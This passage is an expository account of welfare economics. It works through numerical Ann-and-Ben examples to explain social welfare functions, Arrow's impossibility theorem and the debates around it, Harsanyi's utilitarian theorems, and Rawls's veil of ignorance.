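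The functions differ greatly in how much waste they allow. Under the sum of utilities, an equal division beats 100–0 only if each person gets more than about 44.4 units, so 44–44 would lose. Under the product or maximin, even 1–1 beats 100–0, despite wasting 98 units, because any positive utility for Ben is better than none. Adopting either rule means accepting that ranking.

### A scale of ethical positions

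The three functions belong to a single family:

W = Σ u^(1−α)/(1−α)

The symbol Σ denotes a sum over everyone, and α, which is zero or greater, sets how much priority the worse-off receive. In this family, an extra unit of utility for someone with utility u counts in proportion to 1/u^α, so if Ann has twice Ben's utility, an extra unit for Ben counts 2^α times as much as one for Ann.

At α = 0, everyone's utility counts equally and W is the sum of the utilities. At α = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so economists use its limiting case, the sum of the logarithms of the utilities. (Subtracting the constant 1/(1−α) from each person's term does not affect the ranking, and the result approaches log u as α approaches 1.) This sum is the logarithm of the product of the utilities, so it ranks allocations exactly as the product does. As α grows without limit, the lowest utility increasingly determines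 the ranking, and the best division approaches that of maximin.

For Ann and Ben, the condition of equal social value gives

a/b = 4^((1−α)/(1+α)).

| α | Value of a unit for Ben relative to Ann, if she has twice his utility | Best division |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 80–20 |
| 1/2 | 1.4 | 61–39 |
| 1 | 2 | 50–50 |
| 2 | 4 | 39–61 |
| 5 | 32 | 28–72 |
| Without limit | Without limit | 20–80 |

The scale makes it easier to discuss positions between the familiar ones. A person who finds 80–20 too harsh on Ben and 20–80 too harsh on Ann can draw on both lines of thought by asking how much more a benefit should count when it goes to the person who has less. The scale does not determine which value of α is right, and the usual arguments for particular values draw on impartiality, risk and the claims of the worse-off.

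### Changing the numbers and changing the weights

All these results assume that Ann gets twice as much utility as Ben from the same income. Suppose we record her utility as vA = √a instead of 2√a and leave Ben's at vB = √b. Ann's preferences are the same, since she still prefers more income to less. But if the economist still adds up the utilities, he will now maximise √a + √b, and the best division changes from 80–20 to 50–50.

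Nothing about Ann, Ben or anyone's ethics has changed, so the recommendation should not change either. The mistake was to keep the same formula when the scale changed. Each unit on the new scale stands for two on the old one, so the original ethical view is now W = 2vA + vB, which again gives 80–20. Samuelson pointed out in 1947 that a person can use any set of utility numbers that fits the preferences, but must then adjust W to keep all social decisions the same.

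The other functions need the same care. With vA and vB, an unadjusted maximin also gives 50–50, and so does every other member of the α family, because the two people now look identical. The calculation no longer reflects any disagreement between the utilitarian and the defender of maximin. We therefore learn little about distribution from a value of α until we know which utility numbers it applies to. The unadjusted product gives the same allocation after a change of units, but not after every relabelling. If Ann's utility were recorded as a, with Ben's still √b, it would give Ann two thirds of the income.

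W and the utility numbers therefore express an ethical view only together. This is why Bergson and Samuelson treated E, the ranking of allocations, as the basic idea, and W and U as convenient ways of writing it down. They also claimed that preference orderings contain all the information about individuals' utilities that E requires. Social choice theorists later disputed this.

Weights provide another way to change the recommendation. Suppose W = wA·uA + wB·uB, where wA and wB are distributional weights on the utilities of Ann and Ben. The condition of equal social value becomes wA/√a = wB/(2√b), or

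a/b = (2wA/wB)².

With equal weights, the best division is 80–20. If Ben's utility has twice the weight of Ann's, it is 50–50. If Ann's has one and a half times the weight of Ben's, it is 90–10, and if Ben's has six times the weight of Ann's, it is 10–90. Any division that gives both of them something is "optimal" under some set of weights.

A government could therefore start from whatever distribution exists, calculate the weights that fit it, and announce that its policy maximises social welfare. The mathematics would be correct but would not support the distribution. If the existing division is 90–10, defending it by a weighted sum requires counting Ann's utility one and a half times as much as Ben's, and somebody would still have to explain why she deserves the extra weight.

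### Getting to the chosen allocation

Once the best allocation has been identified, there must still be a way to reach it. The usual answer, which relies on the second welfare theorem, is to redistribute what people own and then let them trade.

In the earlier example with bread and wine, Ann starts with six loaves and one bottle, and Ben with two loaves and three bottles. Suppose that each of them ranks bundles by multiplying loaves by bottles, which fits the trades they were willing to make. The totals are eight loaves and four bottles, and in every efficient division that gives both of them something, each has two loaves for every bottle. At any such division both are willing to exchange two loaves for one bottle, so that is the market price. At this price each person's initial goods are worth eight loaves, so trade alone would give each of them four loaves and two bottles.

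Now suppose that the ethical judgement favours Ben, and that the best allocation gives him five loaves and two and a half bottles, leaving Ann three loaves and one and a half bottles. At the market price, Ben's bundle is worth ten loaves and Ann's is worth six. The government takes two loaves from Ann and gives them to Ben. She then has four loaves and one bottle, and he has four loaves and three bottles. When the market opens, she buys half a bottle from him for one loaf, and both end up with the intended bundles. Neither wants to trade further, because each is now willing to exchange bread for wine only at the market price.

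The transfer of two loaves is a lump-sum transfer, which means that nothing Ann does can change its size. Economists call lump-sum taxes non-distortionary, a term that Manski warns is often misunderstood. These taxes still affect behaviour, because they make people richer or poorer.

The theorem requires strong assumptions. Hammond lists those that Samuelson made in 1954: competition must persist, production must not have increasing returns to scale, people must prefer mixed bundles to extremes, and all goods must be private, so that what one person consumes is unavailable to others. The planner also has to know how large the transfers should be, which generally requires knowing everyone's preferences. In 1956 Samuelson added that the transfers would have to take place just before the market reached its final equilibrium, or with foreknowledge of that equilibrium, and admitted that this was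 utopian. Even with the right transfers, supply and demand may balance at several different prices, and the market may settle at one that does not lead to the ethical optimum.

Goods such as national defence, which everyone can benefit from at once, create another difficulty. The government needs to know what they are worth to each person to decide how much to provide, but people can understate this and hope that others will pay. Samuelson wrote that the best solution "exists" and that the problem is how to "find" it.

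Julius Margolis objected in 1955 that the theory assumes away the hardest part of public finance by supposing that somebody has already settled the right taxes and transfers. Samuelson conceded part of the point, accepting that spending on schools and hospitals, even if not fully efficient, might redistribute better than the imperfect taxes governments can actually use.

### When taxes discourage work

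Economists developed a separate theory about the imperfection of real taxes after James Mirrlees published his work on income taxation in 1971. In the utilitarian version that Manski describes, people have the same preferences for consumption and leisure and differ only in their ability to earn. A lump-sum tax on ability would not harm incentives, but the government can see only what people earn. If it taxes earnings, able people may choose to work less.

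Suppose, in the Ann and Ben example, that only Ann can work, and that the effort of earning y units is as bad for her as losing y²/400 units of income. With no tax, she does best to earn 200. The effort is then equivalent to losing 100, which leaves her with a net income of 100, as before. A lump-sum tax would not change how much she chooses to earn, so the government could still reach any division of the 100 units.

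But suppose the government can only tax her earnings at a rate t and hand the money to Ben. She then keeps a fraction 1 − t of each unit and does best to earn 200(1 − t). After subtracting the cost of effort, her net income is 100(1 − t)², and Ben receives 200t(1 − t). Together they have 100(1 − t²), so the loss grows with the square of the tax rate, from one unit at 10 per cent to 25 units at 50 per cent.

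| Ethical view | Best division with lump-sum transfers | Best division with a tax on earnings | Tax rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of utilities | 80–20 | 82.5–16.7 | 9% |
| Product of utilities | 50–50 | 56.3–37.5 | 25% |
| Maximin | 20–80 | 25–50 | 50% |

The frontier has moved inwards everywhere except at 100–0, where there is no tax. It also stops at 25–50, because at tax rates above 50 per cent Ann would cut her work so much that Ben would receive less too. Maximin leaves Ben with lower utility than Ann, about 7.1 against 10, because no available tax can do more for him.

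The condition for the best point also changes. With the sum of utilities, an extra unit would now be worth about 11 per cent more to Ben than to Ann. A lump-sum transfer would close that gap, but the government leaves it open because, at that tax rate, giving Ben each additional unit takes about 1.11 units from Ann.

Mirrlees's problem is much harder than this example, since it has many people of different abilities and the tax rate can vary with income, but W plays the same role in both. The two columns of divisions in the table reflect the same ethical view and differ only in the set of allocations that the government can reach. Two people who disagree about whether the rate should be 25 or 50 per cent may have different values, or different beliefs about how much Ann would reduce her work.

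### The charge that the function is empty

Critics have complained that a general W gives a government no guidance. In the original example, with lump-sum transfers, if we know only that W rises with each person's utility, we can conclude that Ann and Ben should use up all 100 units, but the Pareto principle already implied that. Fleurbaey and Mongin defend the function against several other objections, but they judge it useless for policy decisions in the form Bergson and Samuelson left it, because the two never specified its shape beyond the Pareto principle.

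The reply is that Bergson and Samuelson left the function's form open on purpose. If it were fixed, economists would be choosing society's ethics, which both men wanted to avoid. A utilitarian, an egalitarian or a believer in merit could use their method, but each would have to supply the ethical content. On this view, we should not expect W to rank 80–20 against 50–50 until someone has supplied that content.

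That is a fair defence of the method, and the general function does provide more than the critics allow. It yields the condition of equal social value, which can expose inconsistencies. For example, someone who accepts that Ann gets twice as much utility as Ben from any income, and who also says that we should maximise total utility, cannot consistently recommend a 50–50 split. But an adviser who has to make a recommendation needs a particular W, and the theory gives no reason to choose one over another.

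Samuelson expected society to supply the ethical judgement. Manski observes that societies seldom state their values precisely enough for this. The United States Constitution, for example, refers twice to the "general Welfare" but never defines it. Economists have therefore had to propose welfare functions themselves. Manski uses what he calls pragmatic ones, which rest on some mixture of guesses about society's values, evidence about people's preferences and mathematical convenience. He worries that such functions are often remote from what people want, and that some economists choose them to justify policies they already favour. In the example of the tax on earnings, an analyst who wanted a rate of 25 per cent could get it by setting α at 1. Bergson's method cannot prevent this, but it requires the analyst to state the value of α, so anyone who disagrees can repeat the calculation with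 a different one.

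## Arrow's view: the social ranking must come from citizens' rankings

The American economist Kenneth Arrow agreed with Bergson that choosing among efficient outcomes requires a ranking of them. But he thought a ranking counted as society's only if some rule derived it from the rankings of its members. He then proved that no rule can do this while meeting a few conditions that look mild, and he concluded that Bergson's function was impossible too. Bergson, Samuelson and Little denied that his conclusion followed.

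### A question at RAND

Arrow came to the problem by accident in the summer of 1948, while visiting the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California that worked for the US Air Force. His doctoral thesis on another subject was going badly. In *An Interview with Kenneth J. Arrow* (Kelly, 1987), he recalled a conversation there with the philosopher Olaf Helmer, whose colleagues were applying game theory to conflicts between the United States and the Soviet Union. This troubled Helmer because the theory requires a utility function for each player, and utility functions describe individuals, not countries. Arrow replied that economists had already dealt with this through Bergson's social welfare function. Helmer asked him to write it up.

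Arrow knew the function from Lange's paper and Samuelson's *Foundations*. He thought utility numbers merely represented preference orderings, so he began his exposition from the orderings alone. An obvious way to combine them was to compare alternatives two at a time by majority vote, but he had already found a problem with this in his earlier work on the theory of the firm. He had imagined shareholders with different expectations voting on investments, and noticed that one majority could prefer plan A to plan B, another B to C, and another C to A. At the time he dismissed this as a nuisance. At RAND he considered other voting rules, and within a few weeks he had proved that the problem was general.

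The proof became Arrow's thesis. Bergson sat on the examining committee, and Arrow remembered his questions as searching but very fair. Arrow published the result in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 1950 as *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, and at greater length in his book *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951). He told Kelly that he had until then seen voting puzzles as amusing diversions from serious economics, but this one seemed to him to raise fundamental questions about the "legitimation of collective action".

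### Why start from citizens

Arrow wanted a full social ranking because a government cannot decide what to do by the Pareto principle alone, even when everybody could gain. For example, abolishing a tax on one commodity could benefit everyone under many redistributions of income, and society has to choose one of these redistributions before it can act.

Arrow considered where the social ranking might come from. A dictator or a convention, such as a religious code, can supply one. Consistency is then easy to achieve, because only one will is involved. But voting and markets have to combine the wishes of many people.

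Arrow reasoned that if society's ranking of two outcomes stayed the same however much its members changed their minds, there would have to be a social good independent of what anybody wants. He associated this idea with Plato and noted that people had used it to justify rule by an elite, though he said it did not necessarily imply such rule. He thought such an ideal was meaningless to the modern temperament, and he followed Bentham in deriving the social good from individuals' desires.

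Arrow distinguished a person's tastes, which concern her own consumption, from her values, which also include her standards of fairness. Ann's taste is for 100–0 because she wants more income, but as a citizen she may still believe that 50–50 is best. Markets respond only to tastes, but Arrow wanted the social ranking to depend on values. He also declined to exclude in advance preferences about matters that seem to be none of a person's business. He wrote that there is no formal difference between a man's dislike of factory smoke on his land and his distaste for heathenism in Central Africa, and that deciding which of them should count is itself a value judgement.

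Bergson's W combines people's interests according to one ethical view, whereas Arrow's rule combines people's ethical views. In his 1950 article, Arrow describes the rule as "a method of choosing which social welfare function of the Bergson type" will apply. He called this rule a "social welfare function" too, which confused readers for years. In the 1963 edition of his book, he adopted a better name, "constitution".

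### A majority cycle

The difficulty Arrow had met with shareholders also arises when people divide income. Suppose Ann, Ben and a third person, Cara, have 100 units to share, and each votes for whatever gives them more. There are three proposals.

| Proposal | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Y | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Z | 30 | 20 | 50 |

Ben and Cara both do better under Y than under X, so Y beats X by two votes to one. Ann and Cara do better under Z than under Y, so Z beats Y. But Ann and Ben do better under X than under Z, so X beats Z. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each voter's ranking is consistent.

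If the three people vote on two proposals and then put the winner against the remaining one, the proposal that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the agenda chooses the division. More proposals would not help, because two of the three can always gain by taking something from the third. If voters are self-interested, every division therefore loses to some other.

Arrow's example was a community choosing among disarmament, cold war and hot war. He thought a real case had occurred in then-recent Congresses, which had to choose among no federal aid to education, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and parochial schools.

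### The theorem

A constitution, in Arrow's sense, assigns a social ordering to each profile, a list of orderings with one for each citizen. The social ordering must be complete and consistent, so it cannot contain cycles. The standard version of the theorem, from the 1963 edition, adds four conditions.

Universal domain requires the constitution to produce a social ranking for every possible profile of citizens' rankings, even when those rankings are hard to reconcile.

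Weak Pareto requires society to prefer one alternative to another whenever every citizen does. It is called "weak" because it does not apply if even one citizen is indifferent.

Under the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the social ranking of x and y may depend only on how citizens rank x against y. Arrow illustrated what this excludes with a points system of the kind clubs use. Three voters rank four candidates, and each ballot gives four points to the top candidate, then three, two and one. Two voters rank them x, y, z, w, and the third ranks them z, w, x, y. Candidate x wins with 10 points, and z has 8. If y drops out, x and z tie. They also tie if y stays in but the first two voters move y to the bottom of their lists, which raises z to 10 points. No voter has changed how they rank x against z, but the social ranking of the two has changed, which the condition forbids.

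Non-dictatorship means that no citizen's strict preferences always become society's, whatever everyone else thinks. Someone who agrees with the social ranking on one occasion is not a dictator.

Arrow proved that if there are at least three alternatives and a finite number of citizens, no constitution satisfies all of these requirements. The core of the proof is that once one citizen can overrule all the others on a single pair of alternatives, the remaining conditions extend that power to every pair. Any one of the requirements can be given up to save the rest:

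| Requirement given up | A rule that meets the others |
|---|---|
| A consistent social ordering | Majority voting on each pair |
| Universal domain | Majority voting among an odd number of citizens whose opinions all fit on one left–right scale |
| Weak Pareto | A fixed religious code that ignores what citizens want |
| Independence | The points system |
| Non-dictatorship | One citizen's ranking |

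The 1950 version used somewhat different conditions. In place of weak Pareto, it had two requirements. An alternative could never fall in the social ranking because citizens ranked it higher, and the social ranking could not be "imposed", meaning that for any two alternatives, some set of citizens' rankings had to make society prefer the first to the second. Julian Blau later found a mistake in Arrow's original argument, which Arrow corrected in the 1963 edition.

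In his 1950 article, Arrow chose to relax the demand that a constitution cope with a wide range of opinions, and assumed instead that citizens' orderings are known in advance to be restricted in some way. He admitted that the consistency of the social ordering could also be disputed, but thought that dropping it would have such radical consequences that it was worth exploring what followed from keeping it. James Buchanan, among others, later objected that a society is not a person and need not have a consistent ranking. Arrow defended the requirement by arguing that without a consistent ranking, the outcome depends on the order of the votes or on where society happened to start. The agenda-setter's power over Ann, Ben and Cara is a fair example of this problem.

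### The claim against Bergson

Arrow believed that the same proof applies to Bergson's function. He described Bergson's ethics as combining the Pareto principle with an agreed view about how welfare should be distributed. Given everyone's tastes, these judgements produce a ranking of allocations, which changes if the tastes change. The ethical view therefore assigns a social ordering to every profile of tastes, which makes it a constitution in the mathematical sense. Arrow concluded that "we cannot construct a Bergson social welfare function" that meets his conditions.

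The claim does not apply to the simplest cases, where there is only income to divide and each person cares only about his own share. Everyone then has only one possible ordering, which is that more is better, so the proof has no variety of profiles to use. Arrow acknowledged that any consistent ranking then meets his conditions as long as it is not simply one person's own. Majority voting still produces cycles over Ann's, Ben's and Cara's incomes, but the sum of utilities, for example, does not.

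He took this as a warning about examples with a single good. With eight loaves and four bottles to divide, Ann might get six loaves and one bottle, four loaves and two bottles, or two loaves and three bottles. None of these bundles contains more of both goods than another, so we can't tell how she ranks them just from knowing that she likes bread and wine. The same is true of Ben, who gets the rest. Tastes can then vary enough for the theorem to hold even if nobody cares about anyone else's consumption.

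Mongin (2006), in *A Concept of Progress for Normative Economics*, accepts that Arrow was entitled to replace values with tastes in his theory, and that the proof still holds when people have the self-regarding tastes economists usually assume. The weak point is the conditions. Bergson had plainly accepted a consistent ordering and the Pareto principle, but he had never said that he accepted independence, and Arrow needed to show that he was committed to it. Instead, Arrow repeated that the conditions were reasonable in general, and conceded that independence was "perhaps more doubtful" when applied to tastes. This seems a serious gap, because a proof that nobody can satisfy certain conditions is no objection to a theorist who never undertook to satisfy them.

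### Little, Bergson and Samuelson reply

Ian Little reviewed Arrow's book in 1952 and concluded, as quoted by Mongin, that it "has no relevance to the traditional theory of welfare economics". In Little's view, a welfare function expresses the ethics of a particular person, who ranks the possible states of the economy given people's actual tastes. If those tastes change, that person will form a new ranking, which need not be related to the old one in any fixed way. Arrow's independence condition does require such a relation, because it keeps the social ranking of two allocations the same as long as everybody's ranking of those two stays the same, even if their other tastes change.

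Little also compared Arrow's constitution to a machine. Each citizen feeds in a card recording whether they think x is better than y, and the machine prints a card with the result. That result is a ruling between the citizens' value judgements rather than another value judgement, because a value judgement has to be somebody's. Suppose Ann, as a citizen, believes 50–50 is the best division, but the vote favours 80–20. She can accept the vote as binding without coming to believe that 80–20 is better.

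The point about the machine is the stronger of the two. Someone who holds an ethical principle, rather than a list of verdicts, will apply the same principle when tastes change, so the rankings before and after the change will normally have something in common. A utilitarian who learns that Ben has given up wine applies the same principle to Ben's new tastes. Little was right only that the connection need not be the one Arrow specified. Little's defence was also weaker than it looked, because in the 1970s other theorists produced versions of the theorem for a single, unchanging profile.

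Bergson's answer in 1954 depended on whom the economist is advising. In his view, welfare economists advise individual citizens on the basis of each citizen's own values, and they advise public officials on the same terms. But Bergson recognised that one might instead imagine an official with no ethical aims of his own, who wants only to carry out the values of the other citizens according to some rule for collective decisions. Arrow's theorem is a problem for that official, since no consistent ranking is available to guide him. Bergson did not think that advising him was what welfare economists did or should do.

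Samuelson was not troubled by the charge that a Bergson function might be "imposed", since he thought every ethical system was. Suppose Ann and Ben both believe, as citizens, that 50–50 is better than 80–20, but an adviser who adds up utilities ranks 80–20 higher. She respects their tastes, because Ann would rather have 80 units than 50, but she overrides their unanimous values. On Arrow's view, her ranking cannot be society's. Samuelson would see it as a legitimate ethical ranking that Ann and Ben reject, just as a pacifist's ethics remains coherent even if the whole country votes for war. In 1967 he proposed to "export Arrow from economics to politics".

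Mongin doubts that the economists can dismiss the problem so easily. If their client may hold any ethical view, they have only the menial task of teaching him how to maximise. Yet they wrote as though they knew something about what a suitable social objective looks like, and they never seriously considered one that violated the Pareto principle. A client also seldom arrives with a finished ranking. He has scattered judgements about particular taxes and hospitals, and somebody has to help him turn them into a consistent ranking that takes account of many people's interests. At that stage Arrow's conditions, or versions of them suited to a single profile, are worth considering, even if the client eventually rejects them.

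The complaint about menial work is a little harsh, because working out what an ethical view implies can show its holder that he doesn't believe it. But Mongin is persuasive about how the ranking is constructed. An ethical observer who weighs Ann's interests against Ben's also faces the problem of combining people's orderings, even if he calls the result his own opinion.

### An ethical standard or a fair procedure

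Arrow replied in the 1963 edition that social values lie in what society does through its rules for making decisions, rather than in individuals' welfare judgements, as Bergson held. By "social values" he meant "nothing more than social choices". He called a welfare judgement sterile if it had no connection to a social decision process, because it would lead to no action. He also said that Bergson's description of the ethically neutral official, which Bergson had offered as a view he did not hold, was a good account of the problem Arrow had been trying to solve.

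In Arrow's view, Bergson's function presupposes a constitution, because citizens will hold different functions and something has to determine which one governs policy. Suppose three citizens are deciding how to divide the 100 units between Ann and Ben. One wants to maximise the sum of utilities, another wants to maximise the product, and the third favours maximin. Each has a complete ethical ranking, but they cannot act on any of these rankings until they have a rule for settling their disagreement.

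Majority voting happens to work here. The citizen who favours the sum ranks 80–20 first, then 50–50, then 20–80, and the citizen who favours maximin ranks them in the opposite order. The citizen who favours the product puts 50–50 first and is indifferent between the other two. So 50–50 beats each of the others by two votes to one. There is no cycle because the divisions lie along a single scale, from more for Ann to more for Ben, and each citizen likes a division less the further it is from his favourite. Arrow had worked out this exception independently before finding that the economist Duncan Black had just published it. Arrow wrote in 1950 that a social ranking can exist only if people's social norms are sufficiently similar.

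But the exception is fragile. A citizen might think that only somebody with 80 units could found a school, and prefer that Ben do it. He would then rank 20–80 first, 80–20 second and 50–50 last. If he votes alongside the citizen who favours the sum and a moderate egalitarian who ranks 50–50 first, 20–80 second and 80–20 last, majority voting again produces a cycle. Universal domain requires a constitution to produce a consistent social ranking even when citizens hold rankings like his.

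The technical argument stems from a disagreement about what "social welfare" means. Bergson, Little and Samuelson treat it as an ethical standard that anyone may propose, while Arrow treats it as the output of a fair procedure.

The advantage of treating a social welfare function as a standard is that people can criticise what a fair procedure produces. If Ann and Ben vote to take everything from Cara and split it, they may have broken no rule, but Cara or a bystander can still say that society has become worse. Arrow's theorem does not rule out such a judgement, because one person can have a consistent ethical ranking. But holding such a standard gives nobody the right to enforce it. An economist who tells a minister that social welfare is highest at 80–20 is reporting what follows from somebody's values, and the minister may reasonably ask why those values should prevail over other people's.

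Arrow's answer is more useful to the minister because it provides a reason to comply that does not depend on agreeing with the result. It also makes it harder for a ruler or an expert to pass off his own ethics as the public's. But Arrow's theorem implies that any procedure must lack something most people would want from it. His reply also still relies on value judgments that no vote of the citizens produced. He acknowledged in the 1950 article that his conditions "are of course value judgments", and he proposed them because he thought a good procedure ought to satisfy them. Anyone who prefers one constitution to another is also using an ethical standard of the kind that Bergson had in mind.

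## Arguments for a particular function: impartiality, risk and priority to the worse off

Bergson and Samuelson let the user choose the function W, and Arrow wanted a constitution to determine which W applies. Other writers have argued for a particular W. The economist John Harsanyi derived the sum of utilities from premises about impartiality and rational choice under risk. The philosopher John Rawls started from a similar idea of impartiality but concluded that the worst-off should come first. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a view between the two.

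### An equal chance of being anyone

If a poor man proposes a distribution of income that heavily favours the poor, nobody can tell whether he is being fair or looking after himself. But if he did not know whether he was rich or poor, his proposal could not be biased in this way. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, use this example to introduce an argument that Harsanyi sketched in 1953 and later developed into a theorem.

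Harsanyi's impartial observer treats each allocation as a lottery. To judge 80–20, he imagines an even chance of being Ann, with 80 units and Ann's tastes, or Ben, with 20 units and Ben's tastes. If he knew he would be Ann, he would rank allocations as she does. He chooses among lotteries according to expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern axiomatized in the 1940s.

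That theory measures utility through gambles. A gamble's value is the sum of the utilities of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose Ann's worst outcome, no income, has a utility of 0 and her best, 100 units, has a utility of 1. If she is indifferent between 25 units for certain and an even chance of 100 or nothing, her utility for 25 is ½. The numbers 0 and 1 are arbitrary, but once they are fixed, her choices determine every number in between.

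Suppose the square-root formulas used so far describe Ann's and Ben's choices among gambles, and the observer accepts the common scale on which Ann gets twice as much utility as Ben from any income. He values 80–20 at half of 17.9 plus half of 4.5, or 11.2, and 50–50 at 10.6. He therefore prefers 80–20, despite the risk of being Ben with an income of 20. In general he ranks allocations by average utility, which gives the same ranking as the sum when the population is fixed. In a passage quoted in the forum post *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, Harsanyi claimed to reach this result "without any additional ethical postulates".

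That claim is too strong. The step from ignorance to equal chances relies on the controversial principle that someone with no reason to think one possibility likelier than another should treat them as equally likely. Mongin and Pivato point out that if observers use their own subjective probabilities instead, there will be as many welfare functions as there are probabilities an observer might hold. One can insist on equal chances because Ann and Ben matter equally, and this is a good reason, but it is an ethical one.

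It is also unclear who is choosing. An observer with no tastes of his own seems to have given up his identity, and he may be unable to take on somebody else's. Mongin and Pivato remark that Alice can adopt some of the relevant features of Cleopatra or Shakespeare, but presumably not all of them. Prasanta Pattanaik raised a related problem in 1968. The observer needs some attitude to risk to compare being Ann with being Ben, and impartiality does not determine how cautious he should be.

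### From gambles to a weighted sum

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem of 1955 does without the imaginary observer. It has three premises:

- Each person's preferences over gambles follow expected utility theory.
- Society's ranking of gambles follows it too.
- If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is society, and if somebody prefers one and nobody prefers the other, society prefers it as well. Economists call this the ex ante Pareto principle, because it applies before anyone knows how the gamble will turn out.

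Harsanyi concluded from these premises that social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof that needs little mathematics, and we can adapt that proof to Ann and Ben.

Measure each person's utility from 0 for no income to 1 for 100 units. By the square-root formulas, 64 units give Ann a utility of 0.8, and 36 units give Ben 0.6. Let E be 0 when both have nothing. Now compare two gambles on the toss of a coin:

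- Heads, Ann gets 64 and Ben gets 36. Tails, both get nothing.
- Heads, Ann gets 64 and Ben gets nothing. Tails, Ben gets 36 and Ann gets nothing.

Under either gamble Ann has an even chance of 64 and Ben has an even chance of 36. Both are indifferent, so society must be too. Since society follows expected utility theory, the two gambles must have the same expected value:

½E(64, 36) + ½E(0, 0) = ½E(64, 0) + ½E(0, 36).

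E(0, 0) is zero, so E(64, 36) = E(64, 0) + E(0, 36).

Next, Ann is indifferent between 64 units for certain and a 0.8 chance of 100. If Ben gets nothing either way, society must share her indifference, so E(64, 0) is 0.8 times E(100, 0). In the same way, E(0, 36) is 0.6 times E(0, 100). Writing wA for E(100, 0) and wB for E(0, 100), we get

E(64, 36) = 0.8wA + 0.6wB.

The same steps work for any other pair of incomes, and the proof extends to larger populations.

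The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Ann and Ben make the same choices among gambles, so we can't tell from those choices that she gets twice as much utility from income. To make the weights equal, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Applying it requires comparing Ann's well-being with Ben's.

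The ex ante Pareto principle is also more controversial than it looks. Someone who cares about equality may prefer the first gamble, in which Ann and Ben both gain or both get nothing, to one that is certain to leave one of them with nothing. The principle also counts preferences that rest on mistaken beliefs. Suppose Ann thinks the chance of rain is 60 per cent and Ben thinks it is 40 per cent. They make a bet that gives the winner 20 units of utility and takes 21 from the loser. Each expects to gain 3.6, so the bet is an improvement according to the principle, although total utility will fall by 1 whatever the weather. Mongin called such agreement "spurious unanimity". He proved in 1995 that if everyone follows expected utility theory with their own probabilities, Harsanyi's premises are generally inconsistent when people differ in both beliefs and tastes.

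### Is it a sum of well-being?

Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection that applies even if all the premises are true. Utilitarians want to add up well-being, but the numbers added up in Harsanyi's theorem describe choices among gambles. The cubes of those numbers would represent the same preferences equally well, although one could no longer calculate the value of a gamble by averaging them. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, summarises the objection by saying that expected utility theory is ordinal, but utilitarianism needs cardinal utility.

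Suppose well-being has its own scale, and that people are cautious about it, so that their utility in Harsanyi's sense is the square root of their well-being. In an example from Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, one outcome gives two people five units of well-being each, and another gives one of them ten and the other none. Total well-being is the same, so a utilitarian would be indifferent. But the square roots add up to about 4.5 in the equal outcome and 3.2 in the unequal one, so a society that satisfies Harsanyi's premises would prefer the equal outcome.

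With impartiality added, the theorem links risk and inequality. If it is right to be cautious about risks to one person's well-being, it is also right to be averse to inequality in well-being between people. To reach utilitarianism, Harsanyi would also need people to be neutral about such risks, so that an even chance of doubling someone's well-being or reducing it to zero is as good for her as keeping what she has. The philosopher John Broome found this implausible at first sight.

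In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves replies that the dispute is "a semantic storm in a teacup". She says the critics assume that "well-being" already had a precise scale, and she compares well-being to the size of boxes. We can tell which of two boxes is bigger by seeing which fits through a door, but "twice the size" could refer to length, area or volume. The early utilitarians had not settled what made one gain in well-being twice as large as another, so in her view Harsanyi was free to settle it using gambles.

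This clears Harsanyi of having confused two established quantities, but it weakens his conclusion. There are other ways to measure well-being, such as asking how many years in poor health are as good as one year in good health. Someone who thinks one of these correctly measures how much a person gains has been given no reason to add up Harsanyi's utilities instead. Still, Mongin and Pivato are right that the objection shows only that his utilities might not measure well-being, not that they don't.

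### Diamond's coin

The American economist Peter Diamond attacked the premise that society should follow expected utility theory. In the version of his 1967 example given in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992), a government has one indivisible good to give to one of two identical people. If the good is worth 1 to whoever gets it, the possible outcomes are (1,0) and (0,1), which society regards as equally good.

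The government can give the good to the first person or toss a coin for it. The sum of utilities is 1 however the coin lands, so Harsanyi's function ranks the two policies equally. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives the second person a fair chance. After a shipwreck in 1841, a seaman named Holmes helped to force passengers out of an overloaded longboat. The judge at his trial similarly held that the victims should have been chosen by lot.

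Harsanyi answered in 1975 that society should meet the same standards of rationality as individuals, but as Sen noted, this assumes the point in dispute. Harsanyi's better reply was that people already owe their circumstances to "the great biological lottery produced by nature", and he saw no reason why an official's lottery should be any fairer. Hardly anyone would want the state to reshuffle people's genes at random. The argument for a lottery also seems to require the government to keep tossing a coin forever, because once one person has won, the government again faces a choice between giving her the good and tossing again.

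Epstein and Segal answer that the first toss changes the situation. The loser has had his chance, so he and the winner no longer have equal claims. They also show that a consistent ranking can include a concern for fair chances, for example by multiplying the two people's expected utilities. The toss then scores ½ × ½ = ¼, and giving the good to the first person scores 1 × 0 = 0.

It remains puzzling how the toss can be better than simply handing over the good if both possible results are exactly as good as doing that. Karni (1996), in *Social welfare functions and fairness*, avoids the puzzle by making the fairness of the procedure part of the outcome. Losing a fair toss is then a different outcome from being passed over without one, and Diamond's example no longer counts against Harsanyi's additive function, although someone must first decide how much fair treatment is worth.

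### Rawls and the worst-off

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined people choosing the principles for their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in it. They resemble Harsanyi's observer, but Rawls argued that they should secure the best possible minimum rather than gamble, because they have no basis for assigning probabilities, they are choosing the terms of their whole lives, and some arrangements could be intolerable. Once basic liberties and fair opportunities are in place, his "difference principle" allows social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off group.

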